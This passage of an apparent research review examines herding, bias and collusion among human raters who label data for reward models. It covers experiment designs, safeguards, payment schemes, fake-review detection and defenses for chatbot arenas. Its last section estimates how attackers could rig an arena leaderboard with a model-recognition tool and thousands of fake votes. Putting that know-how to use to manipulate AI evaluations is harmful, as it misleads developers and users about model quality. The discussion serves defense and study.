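Min and colleagues also tried correcting the data by flipping the labels ranked most harmful. In the sycophancy test, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 56% to 72% on pairs where the better answer was less sycophantic, but lowered it from 74% to 68% on pairs where the better answer was more sycophantic. The correction therefore went too far for some pairs, since an agreeable answer is sometimes the right one. The results for length are harder to interpret, because even the model trained on the original labels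 scored only about 49% on the whole test set.

The results depend on the trusted set. When it consisted of pairs in which the better answer was the longer one, flipped labels ranked as more harmful only 20% of the time, far worse than guessing. If a developer took the trusted comparisons from a forum with visible votes, the method could likewise flag the voters who had resisted the crowd. Trusted raters therefore need to judge alone. About 50 comparisons were enough in these tests, as long as they resembled the training data. A trusted set from a different dataset lowered the length result from 80% to 62%.

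The method is also better suited to learnable biases than to arbitrary ones. It flags labels based on how they affect the scores of other answers, and a label that is wrong because of one chance early vote may barely affect those scores.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies measured how much herding among human raters changes a reward model. The researchers either altered the data themselves, by flipping labels or adding slanted pairs, or used forum votes with no independent votes for comparison. No published experiment appears to have trained reward models on the same pairs of chatbot answers, labeled once with other raters' votes visible and once without. Eickhoff ran a similar experiment, but with search rankers instead of reward models.

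In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers showed some people an extra statistic about each of two behaviors they were comparing, which changed their choices, and then trained reward functions on the choices from each group. The study had a different purpose, but replacing the statistic with a vote count would give a basic experiment for measuring how much herding affects the reward model.

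Existing data can't easily replace it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) records what people could see when they made each kind of choice. On Stack Overflow, for instance, someone who accepts an answer to their own question can see the current votes, and other voters see the answers in vote order. But all of them see some trace of earlier choices, so comparing them wouldn't show how they would have judged alone.

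A suitable experiment could use 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers and six randomly assigned groups of raters, with ten votes per pair in each group, for a total of 300,000 votes. Two groups would vote without seeing any tally, while the other four would each see only their own group's votes, like the parallel worlds in Music Lab. The researchers would then train several reward models on each group's labels, because two training runs on the same labels can also give different results.

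Comparing the reward models from the two groups without tallies would show how much reward models differ by chance. If the reward models from the four groups with tallies resembled one another but differed from those two, herding would have created a learnable bias. If the four differed from one another more than chance would explain, the early votes would have had arbitrary effects that did not average out over 5,000 pairs.

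Eickhoff's study could not separate herding from inaccuracy. To do so, the researchers would also train reward models on a copy of the independent labels, with enough random errors added to make it only as accurate as the labels from the groups with tallies. New raters working alone should label a separate set of pairs for judging accuracy. The researchers would then use best-of-N selection and a full training run to test whether any difference in the scores affects the answers users see.

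Real early votes may have little pattern, so two more groups could start with a false vote on every pair. The false vote would go to a random answer in one group and always to the longer answer in the other. If learnable bias is the main danger, the reward model trained on the longer-answer group should score new answers too highly for being long, while the one trained on the random group should mostly show smaller score gaps.

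## Which safeguards reduce herding among honest raters?

Developers can guard against herding without knowing exactly how much it changes a reward model. When raters compare two answers side by side, the simplest safeguard is to hide other people's votes until they have cast their own. This has almost no downside, because these raters don't need a tally to decide what to read. In Eickhoff's experiment, workers were also somewhat more accurate when they couldn't see earlier votes.

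*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) proposes 12 questions for task designers to ask before collecting labels, including whether workers get "some notion of other people's evaluation" of an item. Its review of three years of crowdsourcing studies from one conference found that cognitive biases could have affected the vast majority of them, but that researchers rarely checked for such biases.

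Even if a site hides the tally until a rater votes, a rater who sees it after every vote can learn what the majority likes and may start to predict it on later pairs. It would be safer to hide all tallies until the rater has finished the whole batch.

If a site has to display other people's votes, showing them individually may cause less herding than showing their average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* found that people followed others substantially more when they saw the average of several estimates than when they saw each estimate separately. That experiment used numerical estimates, so it is only weak evidence about how to display votes.

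### Hiding popularity and shuffling the order

*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) is the closest test of hiding and shuffling together. The researchers recruited 1,621 people through online ads and showed each a list of ten science news stories. People picked one story to read and then chose whether to recommend it. As in Music Lab, the researchers ran parallel worlds, with four worlds of about 100 people for each of four designs. In two designs, a bar beside each story showed its number of recommendations relative to that of the most popular story.

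| Order of stories | Popularity visible? | Top story's share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest estimated quality first | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest estimated quality first | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random for each person | No | 19% | 0.35 |

Both safeguards helped. When the stories were listed in order of quality, hiding the bars cut the top story's share from 35% to 27%. Shuffling the stories as well cut it to 19%.

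Chance alone produces some inequality in worlds this small. If about 43 recommendations were spread at random over ten equally popular stories, the top story would get about 18% of them, and the Gini coefficient would be about 0.25. Hiding and shuffling together removed about two-thirds of the inequality beyond this chance level. Some of the remaining third presumably reflects real differences in how much people liked the stories.

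The designs changed which stories people opened. The first story got about 30% of the clicks when the order was random and about 40% when popularity was visible. Once people had read a story, neither its position nor the design had a detectable effect on whether they recommended it. This is encouraging for settings where raters read both answers. But each story had only about 40 readers per design, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Visible votes also did affect how Eickhoff's workers judged documents.

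For paired answers, shuffling just means swapping left and right at random, which adds no work. On a forum, shuffling makes readers look through more weak replies to find the good ones.

### Ranking by quality

A site that wants to guide its readers can rank items by how people respond after reading them. Abeliuk and colleagues used this estimate:

quality = number of recommendations / number of people who opened the story

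Ranking stories by estimated quality, measured as the share of readers who recommend them, prevents a story from staying ahead just because more people saw it early on. Suppose 100 people open one story and 30 recommend it, while 20 people open another and 10 recommend it. The first story has more recommendations, but the second ranks higher because its estimated quality is 50%, compared with 30% for the first.

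When popularity was visible, ranking stories by quality made success significantly more predictable than ranking them by popularity. With the most recommended stories first, each of the four worlds had a different winner, and two of the winners were low-quality stories. With the highest-quality stories first, the four worlds had only two different winners, which were about equally good. But the winners still led by a wide margin, and the Gini coefficient fell only from 0.57 to 0.52.

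The experiment probably exaggerates the gain in predictability. The researchers estimated quality from data pooled across all 16 worlds, so every world with quality ranking listed the stories in the same order at any given moment. Worlds that share an order will tend to have similar winners even if the order is wrong. A real site has data from only one world, and Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that past popularity could bias its estimates. They also could not show that quality ranking cancels the unpredictability that visible popularity causes. They calculated that detecting a difference from random order would take 16 worlds per design, and detecting a difference from quality ranking without the bars would take 50.

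Developers who build labels from forum votes could apply the same idea by dividing a reply's votes by its views. This would fix the problem in the earlier example, where two equally good replies scored 100 and 30 only because more people read the first. But this method requires view counts for each reply, and SHP records only scores and posting times.

### More labels and better warm-ups

Collecting several independent labels for each pair reduces the remaining random error. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But on a fixed budget, collecting five labels per pair means labeling only a fifth as many pairs. A developer could instead collect one label for most pairs and five for a random sample. The sample would be enough to measure how often raters disagree.

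Drawing raters from several workplaces also helps. Suppose the errors of raters in the same workplace have a correlation of 0.2, and the errors of raters in different workplaces are uncorrelated. Ten raters from one workplace then count as 3.6 independent raters, but two from each of five workplaces count as 8.3. Spreading the work this way adds some administration but requires no extra labels.

Raters who never see anyone else's vote can still anchor on the items they judged earlier. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, tested a remedy that adds little work in a series of experiments with 1,640 annotators. The annotators scored how positive 15 food reviews were, from 1 to 5. Some first scored three warm-up reviews, which the researchers left out of the results.

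The researchers measured each annotator's distance from the average score of a large group, beyond the error that whole-number scores make unavoidable. The distance was 0.58 without a warm-up, 0.54 after three random reviews and 0.47 after three carefully chosen ones. The best warm-ups were a moderate review, then a very negative one, then one near the middle of the scale. The same rules reduced the error on hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16. Three warm-ups lengthen a batch of 15 by 20%, but a longer batch by much less.

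Toker and colleagues found that annotators who started with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall. The Bing judges studied by Thomas and colleagues instead tended to repeat their first label. A developer therefore can't correct for anchoring by assuming it will push labels in a particular direction. The warm-up test also treated the average annotator as correct, so it can't detect tastes that all the annotators share.

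### Letting raters talk

Letting raters interact may also help, because one of them may notice a false claim or a bug that the others missed. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from experiments in which people estimate numbers.

Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of a group's estimates without making them more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that the group can then seem to agree on a value far from the truth.

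In 2017, Becker and colleagues found that the effect depends on who sees whose estimates. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* reports that individual estimates and the group average became more accurate in their study when everyone had the same number of connections. Groups were more likely to become less accurate when a few central people had much more influence than the rest, according to *Cultural selection shapes network structure*.

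Equal networks can help because people who are further from the truth tend to change their minds more. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* found this pattern among clinicians making diagnoses.

For example, suppose the right answer is 100 and three people estimate 100, 110 and 150, for an average of 120. Each then sees the average of the other two estimates. If they move 10%, 20% and 60% of the way toward that average, their new estimates are 103, 113 and 123, and the group average improves to 113. But if the first two instead see only the estimate of 150 and move halfway toward it, while the third person doesn't move, the group average rises to 135.

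*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a centralized network also depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

### When agreement helps and when it distorts

A preference label is a choice between two options, so experiments with two possible answers are more relevant. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, cite a 2022 study by Becker and colleagues in which influence tended to help when more than half of a group started out right and to hurt when less than half did. Their own model reproduces this:

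chance of choosing the right answer = (1 − w) × I + w × S(x)

Here I is the chance that a person would choose correctly alone, w is the weight that people give to others' choices, and x is the share of the group that currently has the right answer. The function S exaggerates the majority's share. In the main version of the model, a person who relied only on others and saw 60% of them choose an option would choose it 69% of the time.

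If w is one half, repeated rounds of influence raise the share with the right answer to 75% when I is 60%, but lower it to 25% when I is 40%.

If discussion raises the share of raters choosing the correct answer to a factual question from 60% to 75%, that is an improvement. But when raters are asked which of two condolence letters they like better, there is no mistake to correct, and the same change makes a slight preference look like a strong one. I think this is the main reason to be careful about applying the favorable studies of discussion to preference labels.

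### Judging alone first

One compromise is to have raters judge alone, discuss the pair, and then judge again. The developer locks the first votes before the discussion starts and stores both sets. In Yang and Grenier's simulations, groups settled on the wrong answer less often when everyone first judged alone and then updated together than when people voted one after another.

Experiments with real groups show modest gains:

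- In *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean*, 96 of 147 participants were closer to the truth with their group's agreed estimate than with their own first one. When they estimated individually again after the discussion, only 76 were closer than at first.
- In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six saw one another's estimates between rounds of a guessing game. The median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second.

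Averaging the consensus estimates of several small groups can even be more accurate than averaging the independent estimates of a large crowd. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* notes that researchers have replicated this result in several settings but don't yet understand well when it holds. Keeping the groups separate probably helps, because a mistake that one group reaches through discussion can't spread to the others.

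All of these tasks had right answers, so it is unclear how well the design works for preference labels. A developer could find out by comparing the two sets of votes. The first votes show what raters prefer independently, and on pairs with a checkable answer, the changes between the first and second votes show whether discussion corrected mistakes or spread them.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in how much people resist influence. This fits the finding that more accurate clinicians revised their answers less. On questions of taste, however, resisting influence may only show that a rater is stubborn.

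Discussion takes more of raters' time because each rater votes twice and talks with the others in between. It makes the most sense for difficult pairs where one rater may know something the others don't.

### Training raters and rewording the question

Developers also influence raters on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Booth and Stone tested training and question wording as practical ways to do this. Raters compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The researchers tried to get some raters to favor the route that had earned more points so far, and others to favor the route that showed better decisions. These criteria can conflict, for instance when the vehicle picks up coins while driving away from a much larger reward.

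| What the researchers changed | Choosing by points | Choosing by good decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the same game | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training in one game, then judging another | Clear shift | No meaningful shift |
| Wording of the question | Small shift | No significant shift |

For the last row, a control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

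The researchers suspect that people in the second row were tired. Those who had learned to calculate how good each decision was had to learn a new game afterwards, and they reported more trouble concentrating. Most groups also had only nine or ten people.

Attempts to change people's choices sometimes had unintended results. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to steer people toward one rule significantly shifted their choices toward a different one. Training got people to choose by points, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from the untrained group's choices. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in learning rewards from that rule.

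The study wasn't about herding. Training also carries the risk that raters will pick up their instructors' biases along with the standard, as with the InstructGPT chat room that Coyne describes.

Rewording a question is much cheaper than training raters, and a developer can test a new wording by giving each version to a random half of the raters. For chatbot answers, it would be useful to compare "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer would most people prefer?", since the second practically asks raters to guess the majority's choice.

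### Asking the same rater twice

After collecting labels, a developer can check whether they reflect stable preferences. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks from survey research. The developer can show a rater the same item again later (a test-retest check) or show it reworded without changing its meaning (a rewording check). Large changes in the rater's answers suggest that the rater has no real opinion or is reacting to the wording.

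The researchers applied these ideas to PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful different prompts are. Both use a scale of about 100 points. The researchers looked for cases where someone had rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20% of the similar pairs had such a gap, and 27% of the annotators in the comparison had at least one such pair. In PluriHarms, 91 of 100 annotators had at least one.

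In PRISM, 44 of these cases involved exactly the same prompt and answer. One annotator rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. These proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected cases where the ratings differed.

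PluriHarms looked more closely at 281 comparisons in which an annotator had rated two prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of them, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

A preference between two answers may be more stable than these ratings suggest. Someone who gives an answer 87 points one day and 54 the next might still prefer it to the alternative both times. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison itself to test this.

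### What to do with inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items. A rater who labels 200 pairs would see ten of them twice. If she is truly consistent 85% of the time, her score on ten repeats would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Repeats at this rate can therefore help detect a problem in the dataset as a whole, but they are a poor basis for dismissing individual raters. Screening raters in advance doesn't look promising either, because demographics, politics and personality explained very little of the inconsistency.

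Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent annotators may have been more careful, or some may have rated nearly everything close to 100, which would make them look consistent even if they hadn't read closely. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

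Neither check detects a bias that raters hold consistently. If a whole community takes "helpful" to mean "detailed", its members will give the same answers every time and pass both checks. To find such differences in interpretation, the researchers recommend interviewing raters or testing whether groups that otherwise judge alike respond differently to particular items.

The test can also miss herding, because a rater who copies a visible tally will give the same answer twice if she sees the same tally twice. A developer could measure the tally's effect by showing it on one occasion and hiding it on the other, in random order. If 10% of labels change between ordinary repeats and 18% change when the tally is shown on only one occasion, the extra 8 percentage points would be due to the tally.

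### Discounting raters who make the same mistakes

A developer who already has correlated labels can combine them in a way that accounts for the correlation. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time, but three of them always vote alike. If those three vote for A and the two independent raters vote for B, a majority vote chooses A. But the three matching votes provide only as much evidence as one, so there is effectively one vote for A and two for B, and B has a 70% chance of being better.

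Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed a general version of this correction for yes-or-no questions. Each vote v is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the method answers yes if this total is above zero:

total = b + sum over judges of a × v + sum over pairs of judges of c × v × v′

The number a is the weight of one judge's vote, and b sets the starting point. The last sum covers every pair of judges who both vote yes, and c is the amount their agreement should add or subtract. If judges are equally prone to vote together whether the right answer is yes or no, every c is zero and a weighted vote is enough, as long as the weights allow for the correlation. If they agree more readily when the right answer is no, for example because they all believe the same kind of false statement, their agreement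 on yes should count for less.

The method doesn't need any correct answers. It starts with a guess at them, estimates how the judges behave if the guess is right, uses that to improve the guess, and repeats. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it with six AI judges, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Weighted vote, allowing for correlation | Full method |
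|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These improvements are substantial and require no new labels. But six judges form only 15 pairs, and the researchers had 1,000 to 3,000 items from which to estimate the correlations between them. A thousand human raters form almost 500,000 pairs, and most pairs will never have judged the same item. A developer would probably have to estimate correlations between workplaces or forums instead of between individual raters.

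The method also can't recover information that no judge supplied. If all the judges prefer confident answers and nothing in their votes reveals it, the method will treat that preference as the truth.

### Paying raters by comparing their answers

Paying raters for agreeing with their colleagues gives them a reason to copy. Peer prediction rewards honest answers when the correct ones are unknown by comparing each rater's choice with other people's answers about related items. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for pairwise comparisons in *Carrot and Stick*.

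Suppose Ann compares answers A and B and chooses A. The system picks a third answer, C, and looks up how one rater compared C with B and how another compared C with A. Ann's payment is:

- +2 if C beat B but lost to A
- −2 if C lost to B but beat A
- 0 otherwise

If she had chosen B, the plus and minus signs would be reversed, because if A is better than B, it should be easier for C to beat B than to beat A.

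If the Bradley–Terry scores are 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B, C has a 62% chance of beating B and a 38% chance of beating A. By choosing A, Ann gets +2 about 39% of the time and −2 about 14% of the time, for an average of 0.49. Choosing B would earn her −0.49 on average, and tossing a coin would earn her zero. (Adding a constant to every payment would prevent anyone from owing money.)

Chen and colleagues proved that if raters have similar tastes and everyone else is honest, each rater earns the most on average by being honest. They also tested the payment formula on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But the researchers calculated these payments without paying anyone, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the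 money. They also chose people with fairly similar backgrounds, although they report that the method held up when they relaxed this restriction.

The assumption of similar tastes is a serious limitation for preference data. If Ann prefers B but knows that most people prefer A, she earns more by lying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for polarized questions such as politics. A visible tally would make the problem worse by showing Ann what most people prefer, so anyone who uses peer prediction should also hide the votes.

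Raters could also earn money by following an obvious shortcut. If everyone picks the longer answer, and the three answers are in random order of length, the average payment is 0.67. Honest raters could earn at most the same amount if they all agreed perfectly, and would earn less if they sometimes disagreed. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes raters act only on their impression of which answer is better. Peer prediction is therefore better at discouraging random clicking than at preventing a shared bias.

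*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested a different basis for bonuses, using actual preference data. Golden questions are items with known answers that a developer mixes in with ordinary ones. The researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific, a site for online studies, and gave each nine pairs of answers, two of which were golden. For the golden questions, they chose pairs where a reward model gave one answer more than a 99.99% probability of being better.

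With only two golden questions, someone who clicks at random has a 25% chance of getting both right. Questions this easy are unlikely to catch herding, because raters have the most reason to copy when they find a pair difficult. If the reward model was trained on herded labels, the questions it predicts with the most confidence may reflect the same bias, so the bonus would go to raters who share that bias.

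## How well can coordinated raters be caught or neutralised?

Hiding votes and rewarding honest answers do little against people who agreed on their votes beforehand. A platform can try to identify such a group and discard its votes, or it can count votes in a way that limits any group's influence. Most of the evidence on identifying these groups comes from fake product reviews, which researchers have studied for almost twenty years.

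### From single reviews to groups

Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.14 million people. They read a large number of them but couldn't reliably spot fakes, because a careful fake reads like any other review. So they searched for copying. They split each review into pairs of neighboring words and called two reviews duplicates if at least 90% of all their word pairs appeared in both. Duplicates from different accounts, or from one account on different products, were almost certainly fake. They ignored repeats by one person on one product, since the customer might have clicked submit twice.

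Analyzing the text of reviews catches only careless fakes. A text classifier in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* was nearly 90% accurate, but on a set of reviews built for research. People who write fakes for money try harder. The economist Brett Hollenbeck explains in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that they write what looks like an authentic review to get past Amazon's filter. Copied wording is an even weaker clue now that language models can produce fifty differently worded reviews about as easily as one. Preference votes are harder still to check this way because they usually come with no explanation to analyze.

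*Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) looked for accounts that repeatedly reviewed the same products. In one example, three Amazon accounts had each given five stars to the same three products within four days, and had reviewed nothing else. The texts weren't similar, and each reviewer looked genuine when viewed alone. Other customers had unanimously voted five of the nine reviews helpful.

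The researchers listed every group of two or more accounts that had reviewed at least three of the same products, and found 7,052 such groups among 53,469 reviewers. They scored each group on signs of collusion, such as how close together its reviews were posted and how far its ratings differed from everyone else's. For example, if a group gave a product an average of 5 stars and other customers gave it 3, the deviation was 2 out of a possible 4, or 0.5.

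Eight employees of online shopping companies separately judged 2,431 of the sets and agreed very well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that groups are much easier to judge than single reviews. That is plausible, but they had given all eight judges the same list of warning signs, which would raise agreement whether or not the signs were right. The method misses groups that work together only once or twice.

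### Finding a dense group step by step

Listing every possible set of accounts becomes impractical on a large site. A faster approach treats accounts and products as points in a network, draws a link for each review, and searches for a part of the network with unusually many links. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, scored a group of accounts and products like this:

density = number of links inside the group / number of accounts and products in it

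Suppose a seller pays reviewers P, Q, R and U to review products 1, 2 and 3. U also reviews product 4, to look normal. Two honest customers are active too: S reviews products 1 and 4, and T reviews 4 and 5. The algorithm starts with everybody and repeatedly removes whichever account or product has the fewest links left:

| Removed | Links left | Accounts and products left | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
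| Nothing yet | 17 | 11 | 1.55 |
| Product 5 | 16 | 10 | 1.60 |
| T | 15 | 9 | 1.67 |
| S | 13 | 8 | 1.63 |
| Product 4 | 12 | 7 | 1.71 |
| P | 9 | 6 | 1.50 |

The density keeps falling after that. The algorithm continues until nothing is left, then returns the densest group it found along the way, which here is the four paid reviewers and their three products. It has to continue to the end because the density can fall and rise again, as it did when S left. Hooi and colleagues proved that the returned group is at least half as dense as the densest group in the network.

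U's review of product 4 didn't help, because the paid group has 12 links and seven members with or without it. The full method also gives less weight to links with popular products, so that a bestseller doesn't look suspicious merely for having many reviews. A link to a product with 1,000 reviews counts about a third as much as a link to a product with five.

Hooi and colleagues ran the method on 1.47 billion follower links that another team had collected from Twitter in 2009. It returned a group of 4,031 accounts that, on average, each followed 68% of a set of 4,313 others. The researchers checked a sample of these followers by hand, mixed with accounts from outside the group so that the checkers didn't know which were which. They judged 57% of the sampled followers to be fraudulent or found them deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of outside accounts with similar numbers of followers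 and 12% of random ones. So the method found a concentration of fraud, but 43% of the sampled followers showed none of these signs.

A seller with many accounts can avoid creating a dense group. If twelve accounts each review one of the three products, the seller still gets twelve fake reviews, but the density falls from 1.71 to 0.80, the same as for the two honest customers and the three products they reviewed. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to this tactic, and describes a campaign on the Chinese site Weibo that used 3 million accounts to follow just 20 users. Dense-group methods work best when accounts are scarce enough that fraudsters have to reuse them. These methods are still in use, and *Dupin* (2025) describes a fast version, developed with the Southeast Asian company Grab, that looks for groups abusing Grab's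 payment and delivery services.

### What happened with known cases

Researchers usually don't know which reviews are fake, so they can't tell how often a detection method is right. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, avoided this problem by monitoring Facebook groups where Amazon sellers offered refunds in return for five-star reviews. There were about 23 such groups on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each. They identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews and compared them with 2,714 competing products.

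Two products counted as connected if the same person had reviewed both. Products with bought reviews were closely connected because their sellers drew on the same limited pool of paid reviewers. The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest:

| Information used | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
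| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| Everything | 83% | 12% |

The network was the best single source overall, and sellers would find it costly to disguise, since they would need a larger pool of reviewers. But the words produced the fewest false alarms. (Some of the "wrongly flagged" products may have bought reviews elsewhere without the researchers noticing.)

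False alarms would matter more on a real site, where review buyers are probably rarer than in this sample. Suppose 500 of 10,000 products have bought reviews. The classifier that used everything would catch 416 of them but also flag about 1,130 of the other 9,500, so 73% of the flagged products would have no bought reviews. That may be acceptable if a person investigates each flagged product, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans.

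He and colleagues also tried to find buyers without using known cases. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters and found that two clusters, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. However, they identified the suspected buyers with their own classifier, which used much of the same network information as the clustering, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

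The newest results look stronger. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to identify 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had observed independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that had appeared in Facebook recruitment groups. Many of these reviewers are real people who bought the product, so neither a "verified purchase" label nor a test for AI-written text would expose them. Overgoor and colleagues estimate that nearly one in five five-star Amazon reviews in a 2023 collection belonged to a structure that strongly suggests recruitment. Some of those reviews may be genuine, because honest customers review the same products. The 92.2% detection rate is impressive only if the method also leaves most honest reviewers unflagged, which that rate doesn't measure.

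### What carries over to preference data

Reviewers choose what to review, and much of the evidence against paid reviewers is that they keep choosing the same obscure products. Raters often have no such choice. An arena picks the two models, and a developer assigns pairs to its paid raters, so two raters who judged the same items have done nothing suspicious. Investigators have to look at how people voted and when. How much they can see depends on where the labels come from:

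| Source of labels | Useful evidence | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Which accounts voted for the same comments, and when | The forum knows who voted, but a dataset such as SHP contains only scores |
| Arena votes | Accounts, timing, prompts, and votes for or against each model | No purchases, and few shared prompts because users write their own |
| Paid raters | Complete work history and repeated items | Raters don't choose their items |
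| Feedback inside a chatbot | Account history and conversations | Usually nobody else judges the same answers |

Short account histories are a common problem for detection. In Jindal and Liu's data, 68% of reviewers had written only one review. If most accounts on an arena also vote only a few times, a coordinated group could hide among them by casting only a few votes from each account.

Shared mistakes are probably the most useful evidence of coordination among paid raters. Suppose two raters are each right 70% of the time and judge 100 comparisons with known answers. They should both be wrong on about nine if they work independently, but on about 30 if one copies the other. However, 1,000 raters form almost 500,000 pairs, so a rule that flags one innocent pair in 1,000 would produce about 500 false positives. Honest raters also tend to make the same mistakes on hard comparisons, which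 adds to the false positives. The developer should therefore look for shared mistakes only among comparisons of similar difficulty, and check any suspicious match on new comparisons.

The other gap is a lack of known fraud to train detectors on. Researchers could watch sellers recruit fake reviewers in a visible marketplace. Nothing comparable seems to be available for preference votes, and the arena cases showed that confirmed manipulation is rare. A platform could hire people to coordinate votes on a private copy of its site and train a detector on the results. But the detector would learn the tricks those people thought of, and real attackers might use others. Training on fake reviews written for research has the same weakness.

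### When an honest group looks coordinated

None of these methods directly detects an agreement to cheat. If P, Q, R and U were friends in a book club who had honestly reviewed the same three novels, the network and the algorithm's answer would be the same. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that many people reviewed the iPod, iPhone and iPad because they liked Apple products. Honest groups can also hide dishonest ones. If six enthusiasts each reviewed the same six products, their density would be 36/12, or 3, and the algorithm would return them before the paid reviewers. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudulent group is unlikely to stand out if it is much less dense than the densest honest group.

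In preference data, discarding such a group could remove the opinions of a forum or language community whose taste differs from the majority's. An arena could help separate taste from collusion by looking at comparisons where the group's favorite model made an error that anybody can check. Honest fans should usually vote against the model there, while people paid to promote it have a reason to vote for it anyway. A sudden burst of votes can also suggest collusion, although a link posted on a popular forum can bring a burst of honest votes.

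Platforms can choose penalties that do less harm when detection is wrong. He et al. advise against banning sellers automatically, partly because a seller could then buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it banned. They prefer making suspected products less visible. In an arena, even reducing a model's visibility would give people a reason to cast obviously fake votes for a rival. Reducing the weight of suspicious votes without penalising the model seems safer, because framing a rival would then gain nothing.

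### Defenses tested for arenas

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* was a collaboration with Arena's developers. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that try to tell people from programs. The researchers assessed such measures by what they would cost an attacker:

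cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of a tool that recognizes models

The recognition tool would cost an estimated $440, which is almost all the attacker would spend if the site had no defenses. In the simulation, moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 false votes, but the attacker had to go through 206,000 comparisons to find enough that included the model. If the site allows 100 comparisons per account, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts. At an assumed 50 cents per account and a fifth of a cent per CAPTCHA, the total, including the tool, would be about $1,900. This is still cheap for a company that expects to profit from a high rank.

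Rejecting repeated prompts seemed to make an attack far more expensive. The researchers estimated that training a recognition tool for each new prompt would cost $2.20, or about $450,000 for 206,000 comparisons. But Min and colleagues' later results undermine that estimate. They trained one tool to tell 25 models apart and tested it on prompts that weren't in its training data. For answers from three models on the real site, it identified the right model in 22 to 30 of 30 cases, depending on the model and the type of prompt. An attacker with such a tool wouldn't need to retrain it for each prompt.

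The defenses also affect honest users. Requiring a login may change who votes and what they ask. The researchers suggest the median number of queries per user as one possible limit, but this would restrict up to half of honest users.

They also tested a way to spot suspicious voters. It calculates how likely a person's votes would be if she had typical preferences, and flags her if they are less likely than 99% of simulated typical users' votes. Suppose a voter judges ten pairs in which 80% of people prefer one model, and she picks the less popular model six times. A typical user would do that at least six times in only 0.6% of cases, so the test flags her, but it wouldn't if she had picked it five times.

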